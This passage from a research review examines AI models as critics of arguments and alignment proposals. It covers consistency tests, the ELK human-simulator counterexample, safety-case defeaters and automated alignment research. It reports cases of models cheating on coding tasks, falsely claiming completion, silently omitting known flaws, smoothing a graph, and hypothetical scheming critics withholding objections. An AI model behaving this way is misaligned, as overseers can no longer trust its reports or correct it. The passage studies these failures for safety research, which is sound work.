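Other teams have begun using LMCA to look for side effects of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources, and found that this left the models' conceptual reasoning largely unchanged.

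### Judging objections and writing them

The index measures only how well a model judges objections that someone else has already written, but a critic also has to find them. A model might immediately see that the second is/ought critique is right when it reads it, but never think of it when it reads the argument alone. LMCA therefore can't measure a critic's recall, which is the share of good objections it finds. Measuring recall would also require a complete list of the good objections to a philosophical position, and nobody has one.

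Cooper and colleagues also describe a way to test how well models write critiques. For a position that already has three expert-rated critiques, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it after reading the instructions and the three rated examples. The researchers report that these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index, but they give no scores for how well models write critiques.

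The weak model-written critiques in the dataset can't fill this gap. The researchers had models write a large number of critiques and had the best model judges rate them. They then chose some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, including some they overrated. Critiques chosen this way are not a fair sample of what a model writes.

A good judge could still make a weak writer useful. If one in twenty of a model's critiques is valuable, a judge that identifies it can save a person from reading the other nineteen. This works only if the writer sometimes produces a good critique and the judge doesn't rate a fluent but empty one higher.

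### Training a judge to reject empty criticism

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that a model could badly overrate critiques of arguments that have no agreed answer, and that a small amount of training largely corrected this. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, read each position and critique and then gave a single digit from 0 to 9. The final rating was the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, rather than the most likely digit alone. This method produces the same rating every time and takes much less computation than having the model write out its reasoning.

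The team trained the model on a few hundred expert ratings, with no explanations. They trained it to concentrate its probability on digits close to the expert's rating. If training had rewarded only the right average, the model could have matched a middling rating by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 9.

They repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the data into training and test critiques. Training reduced the ranking error on the test critiques every time and closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. In one of the five test sets, 100 critiques were close to worthless, with an expert rating of 0.1 or less:

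| Worthless critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before | Rated 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The rows may differ because Qwen took fluent or confident writing as a sign of quality. The way critiques were selected for LMCA could also explain part of the difference. Model judges helped select the model-written critiques, so the dataset probably contains more of the kind that such judges overrate. The 29% is therefore likely to be higher than the rate for ordinary model-written critiques that are equally bad. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak, because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

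The percentages also represent only about 17 model-written critiques and 4 human-written ones. Before training, Qwen gave even the worthless human-written critiques an average of 0.62, which on LMCA's scale means more than a significant problem for the position. A preference for the style of model-written text therefore can't be the whole explanation.

A judge could also stop giving high ratings to bad critiques by lowering all its ratings, but that can't explain the lower ranking error because it wouldn't change the order of the critiques. Qwen may also have learned to recognise and distrust the style of model-written text. The researchers tested this with reworded critiques and with Mandarin translations. The trained model kept its advantage on the reworded versions, but on the translations it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five test sets.

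Longer training seemed to help with both languages. In one test set, the error on English critiques fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve. On the Mandarin versions, it fell from 0.098 to 0.084 and then to 0.055. These results make it unlikely that the model had only memorised particular wording, but it may still have relied on superficial clues rather than following the arguments, because some clues, such as a list of vague points, would remain after both rewording and translation.

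The team hopes to use judges like this one to train models to write better critiques. That would be a harder test of the judge, because a model trained to get high ratings from it might learn to write kinds of bad criticism that it still overrates. The team expects this to be a major problem. They would then need experts to rate the new critiques, because the judge's ratings could rise while the critiques got no better.

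### Testing for consistency

ACCoRD, short for Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains, provides a check that doesn't depend on experts' opinions of an argument. It asks separate copies of a model for probabilities or preferences on related questions and tests whether the answers fit together. Suppose one copy gives a 30% probability that a perfect digital copy of a brain would be conscious. Another gives a 40% probability that it would be conscious *and* would have moral rights. Both answers can't be right, because two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. In general,

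P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

Inconsistent answers show that the model has made a mistake, even if nobody knows whether a digital brain would be conscious. The test doesn't show which answer is wrong, but Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a subject as a good reason not to trust the model's reasoning about it by default. Models generated nearly 14,000 such tests of 18 types, and an automatic process checked them. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers also checked and approved.

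Such failures are common. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' probabilities broke simple rules, including the one above. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that models often failed tests involving negation, and that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones on some tests of implication. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a related measure of how often a model applies a concept the same way when it writes an answer as when it evaluates one. A critic that scored poorly on this measure might object to a step in someone else's argument that it would use in its own.

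But a consistent critic can still be wrong. Suppose a critic treats any premise containing the word "ought" as a moral claim. It will endorse the failed objection to the argument about Aunt Dahlia and the same objection to every similar argument. Its verdicts are consistent because they all follow from the same mistake. A person with a coherent but false theory of ethics would pass the same tests.

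The experiment with Qwen provides a real example. Even before training, the model gave almost the same rating to a critique and to a reworded version of it, yet it also rated nearly a third of the worthless model-written critiques 0.9 or higher.

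## Looking for holes in alignment proposals

An alignment proposal is a plan, method or argument for making an AI system do what its overseers intend. Experiments can test parts of a proposal, but its most important claim is often about a future system that nobody can yet build or safely test. Critics therefore have to rely largely on argument, as they do with the philosophical positions in LMCA, but their objections can still be precise enough for other people to check.

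### A plan to make a model report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, works through a series of proposals and the objections that defeat them. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera, having been tampered with, kept showing it in place.

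To predict that video correctly, the model must in some sense know about the tampering. The researchers want to train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to reveal this knowledge when someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

The simplest proposal is to train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand, rewarding it for the answers they would give. It might then answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow. This is plausible because the model already has to understand what is happening, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

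The counterexample is a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator, and they call the honest reporter the direct translator. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the two would answer as follows:

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Yes | Yes |
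| Theft that people can see | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a tampered camera | No | Yes |

Only the first two kinds of scene appear in training, so both reporters get the same reward. If the people who label the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator gets a higher reward because it copies the mistake.

Suppose a critic makes a vaguer version of this objection, saying only that the reporter trains on easy scenes and might get hard ones wrong. That is true of almost any trained model. The critic hasn't described a bad reporter that training might produce, so the researchers have nothing specific to prevent. The critic also hasn't distinguished dishonesty from ignorance. If a thief deceives the prediction model too, even an honest reporter will give the wrong answer, and the proposal wasn't meant to prevent that.

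Christiano and colleagues require a counterexample to show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Asking what the reporter would say if half of a broken diamond remained on the pedestal doesn't qualify, because people could reasonably disagree about the right answer.

The researchers describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker:

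1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail.
3. The builder says what the reporter should do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder's reply succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

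The human simulator example assumes that people and the model both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how some events affect the probability of others. Real models are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues don't accept this as an objection to the example. They want a method that works however the model happens to reason, so one possible failure is enough to rule it out.

Under this standard, the breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, which makes objections easier to judge but limits what they establish. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce, and someone deciding whether to use a particular system would want to know.

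A change to the proposal can also defeat the objection. In the next round, one person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the scene. The operator might exploit one of a hundred flaws that people could think of in the camera's software, while the observer considers only three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would now give wrong answers in training.

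The breaker's new counterexample is a reporter that considers every flaw people could think of. It would do as well in training as an honest reporter, but it would still miss an attack that exploits physics no person understands.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives another example. The human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe on camera, while the direct translator's answer changes, so one proposal is to reward reporters for giving more varied answers. The counterexample is a reporter that randomly picks a possible explanation of the video and answers as if it were true. A critic who had said only that a reporter could exploit the reward would have been right, but would have skipped the hard part, which is describing a reporter that does so.

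### Models that look for gaps in safety cases

A researcher could give a model one of these proposals and see whether it finds the counterexample. But the proposals and counterexamples are public, so a model that describes the human simulator may be reproducing the report from its training data. A fair test would need proposals that are not in that data.

Controlled measurements of how many flaws models find in alignment proposals are hard to find, and there may be none. Developers may have run less formal tests and described them in system cards or risk reports, where they discuss a model's abilities and dangers. The closest measurements come from safety engineering for other kinds of system.

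Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. A safety case is a kind of assurance case, and engineers call an objection to a claim in such a case a defeater. For example, if the claim is that a drone has enough charge to complete its mission, one defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

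*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters that people had already listed for two assurance cases. The first case covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The second was a fragment about a drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The model received one claim at a time, with no description of the system, and had to list every defeater it could find. Two of the researchers then compared its answers with the human lists.

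GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%. Recall was therefore between just over half and 86%, depending on how much credit partial matches get.

GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with defeaters based on an unstated assumption. One claim concerned a device that monitors a 10-megahertz signal to decide whether the beam may continue. The human defeater was that this might be the wrong signal to monitor, because a similar one might make the device permit the beam when it shouldn't. GPT-3.5 produced no defeater about the choice of signal. Alignment proposals can also fail because of an unstated assumption. The simplest plan for the vault assumes that only an honest reporter would match people's answers in training.

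When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for more defeaters to the drone case, it produced five that they had overlooked but found reasonable. One was that the drone might use extra power to avoid repeated interference, such as bird attacks. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched defeaters, including some about budgets, but Gohar and colleagues do not report its precision. The results are also too old to show what current models can do.

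Later research on defeaters still depends heavily on people. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls using language models promising but says that existing methods have limited coverage and rely on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes scoring model-written defeaters automatically, to reduce the subjective bias of manual review. The paper tests this method on the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for alignment proposals. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that earlier research had used language models to write assurance cases and find defeaters, but not to automate the review of a case.

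Reviewing a whole safety case can reveal problems that don't appear in any single claim. Feakins and colleagues object that developers writing safety cases for advanced AI tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, engineers also have to justify the decisions they made throughout the design. A model given only one claim about test results can detect flaws in those results, but it can't detect that the case leaves out how the developer trained the system.

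Weak objections can mislead readers as well as waste their time. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial or "confidence-inflating" defeaters can undermine the evaluation of an assurance case. Suppose a developer publishes a plan with thirty model-written objections and a convincing answer to each. If all thirty are as vague as the complaint about easy training scenes, the plan looks thoroughly tested even though nobody has seriously challenged it. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording how severe each defeater is and why someone included or dismissed it, so that other reviewers can check the reasoning.

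### Reviewers persuaded by the write-up

Accounts by people who use models to review research are less systematic than *CoDefeater*, but closer to alignment work. Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 post for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, gives a detailed account based mostly on his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often had one copy of a model do a task and another review it. On fairly straightforward work, the reviewer gave a reasonable picture if he told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions.

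On harder tasks, reviewers sometimes accepted write-ups that claimed success the work had not achieved, occasionally even when they had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs with cheating and exaggerated results accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress.

Models also failed to mention flaws that they could recognise. Greenblatt had them build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but it immediately pointed out the flaw when he asked whether there were any issues. On another occasion, he wasted time having a model merge several solutions before he learned that one was blatantly cheating, which the model identified as soon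 as he asked.

Asking directly for problems therefore helps, but it has drawbacks. Greenblatt found that a model sometimes took such a request as a hint that there was a problem, and one model repeatedly asked him where the problem was when there was none. In the forum discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, someone who runs a software security company says that when a model finds no real security flaw, it often reports "vacuous" ones, which accurately describe the code but aren't problems.

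Asking a model directly whether there are mistakes can also give false reassurance. The same discussion quotes Matthew Schwartz, a physicist who used Claude to write a paper and asked it to double-check for mistakes. Eventually it found no more, but one graph was still misleading. Claude had left out a source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and had adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

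These descriptions don't include counts, and Greenblatt says that his tasks were unusually hard to do and to check. One participant in the discussion, who works at an AI company, argued that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly, and Greenblatt agreed. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems would be much less serious within a year on tasks like his. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking may not be much easier than doing the work, as is the case with many alignment proposals.

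Making the reviewer compare a write-up with the underlying work offers some protection. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce deception, flattery and eight other faults in smaller models. An agent had to describe each method in a short paper before it saw any results, so it couldn't change its explanation to fit them. One monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. Another rejected the paper if it differed materially from the code or omitted an essential detail.

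This arrangement prevents some misleading claims, but good results from the approved methods wouldn't show how often the monitors were wrong. It also requires code to compare with the description. When a proposal is only an argument, the reviewer has to judge the argument itself.

### Whether researchers should rely on AI critics

OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, which Jan Leike helped write, proposed training models to help people evaluate AI systems and eventually training models to do alignment research. It assumed that evaluating this research, especially with a model's help, would be much easier than producing it.

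The vault example gives this assumption some support. Thinking of the human simulator takes insight, but once someone has described it, a reader can quickly confirm that it would give the same answers in training as an honest reporter. It may also be worth reading several bad objections to find one that prevents a disaster.

Cooper and colleagues also argue that once models can do research on AI risk as well as human experts, they might produce far more of it than people could unaided. How well society handles the risk may therefore depend on whether models become good at this work before they become dangerous. But in August 2026, the best model on LMCA was well below the estimated ceiling.

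Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this strategy could fail even if no model deliberately sabotages the research. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, including on assessing their successors.

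Bowkis and colleagues base part of their argument on Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success, while a fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies, does not. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Citing Leike again, they write that there has been little progress in training models to do such tasks reliably.

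Training on human approval makes this worse because it removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose a body of research contains 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. That leaves 10 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, which is far fewer overall, but most are now the kind that reviewers miss. A critic trained on the same reviewers' ratings could learn to miss them too.

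Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether another model is scheming and names the test file `scheming_test.py`. If the model being tested can see the file name, the name reveals the test, and good behaviour is then only weak evidence that the model isn't scheming.

Errors can also arise when researchers combine correct results. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the papers would reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to 0.1% if the theory were right, but would show nothing if it were wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the probability of scheming is

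0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

This is about fifty times the estimate of someone who took the theory for granted. A critic that checked each paper separately could approve all ten and miss the problem. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share uncertainties. This differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate an error.

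One reply is that people will keep evaluating the most important results for some time, so they can notice a shared mistake and change the models' instructions. Most of the small judgements in a research project may not matter much anyway. This reply is reasonable for mistakes that people can recognise, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about mistakes that people can't. Reviewers also may not know in advance which of the small judgements made throughout a project will affect its conclusion.

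Another reply is to use models from several companies as critics. Their errors should overlap less, but the models may still share training data and methods, and there is little evidence from code review that a second model removes shared blind spots.

Supporters can also point out that human research contains undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and note that physicists believed for decades in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments corrected them. In alignment research, a developer might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. This is a good reason for caution about any safety assessment, but it doesn't show that AI critics make assessments worse. That depends on whether the errors the critics catch outweigh the unjustified confidence they create, which the paper doesn't measure.

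The evidence from current models is also indirect. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of cases. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Chen and colleagues respond to the argument by choosing problems that benchmarks can score. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. It therefore matters less whether a critic or a person finds each method convincing. But a language model judges some of the benchmarks, and people still have to decide whether a high score on a test of deception means that a model is honest. Chen and colleagues count eliciting latent knowledge among the problems that are much harder to supervise.

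*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post by a researcher at Anthropic, takes an intermediate position. It strongly supports automating alignment research, but argues that people must keep working on the hardest problems themselves, because otherwise they won't know what they need the models to do or how well the models are doing it. The author thinks people can understand current models' behaviour by reviewing it directly, so the most difficult form of the problem has not yet arrived.

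### What a critic's silence shows

A critic may raise no objection to a plan because the plan is sound. Or the plan may have a flaw that the critic lacks the ability to find, misses because it shares the assumption that hides it, or recognises but doesn't report. The more common these failures are, the less reassuring a lack of objections should be.

Suppose that half of all plans have a serious flaw, and that a critic objects to 60% of the flawed plans and 20% of the sound ones. The probability that a plan is flawed when nobody objects is then:

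| Review | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One critic | 33% |
| Three critics whose errors are unrelated | 11% |
| Three critics that always agree | 33% |
| One critic that reports only half of the flawed plans it recognises | 47% |

Adding more critics provides little or no further reassurance if they all share the same assumptions. Copies of one model may come close to doing so, particularly if they all read the same persuasive write-up. In the last row, the critic still recognises 60% of the flawed plans, but it so often fails to mention the flaws that a lack of objections is almost no evidence that a plan is sound.

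A critic can fail to mention a flaw without intending to deceive, as when Greenblatt's model displayed the faulty data without comment. A scheming critic might withhold a flaw deliberately, even if asked directly. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside to show that the plan could fail without it, but anyone relying on a critic would have to consider it.

Developers can test for some of these problems. If a critic reports a flaw only when asked about it, it had not been reporting everything it could recognise. Developers can also plant a flaw in a plan and see whether the critic objects. Success shows that the critic can find flaws of that kind, but developers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

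The 60% and 20% in this example are invented. Nobody can do the calculation with any confidence for real alignment proposals until someone has measured how often critics object to flawed plans and to sound ones.

### Blind tests with faulty research

*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a researcher's post about their own earlier paper, describes a test of the people who would have to catch these errors. Organisers would give AI safety researchers faulty research or a faulty model, without telling them about the flaws, and record whether they noticed. Researchers who missed fairly simple flaws would be unlikely to catch more complicated ones.

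The author apparently had not run the test, thought it mostly wouldn't work in its current form, and was no longer seriously pursuing it. It is unclear whether anyone else has run it since. The post mentions one similar experiment, in which several teams that study the internal workings of models examined a model that other researchers had tampered with. That experiment tested whether people could find something wrong with a model, which is different from finding a mistake in research about the model.

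Bowkis and colleagues propose a version that includes AI critics. One team would have a model hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with help from AI agents. The researchers would then record which errors the second team missed, how serious they were and which review methods worked best.

To find out whether the critics helped, the organisers would also need a team to review the same papers without critics, and some sound papers to measure false alarms.

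Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends, because its outcome is known but the model can't have memorised it. A test of critics could use alignment proposals that someone later defeated with a counterexample. A critic would get credit for finding that counterexample or a different one that meets the breaker's requirements. The organisers could estimate how often critics raise false alarms by using recently published proposals that have survived serious attempts to break them, although some of these might have flaws that nobody has found.
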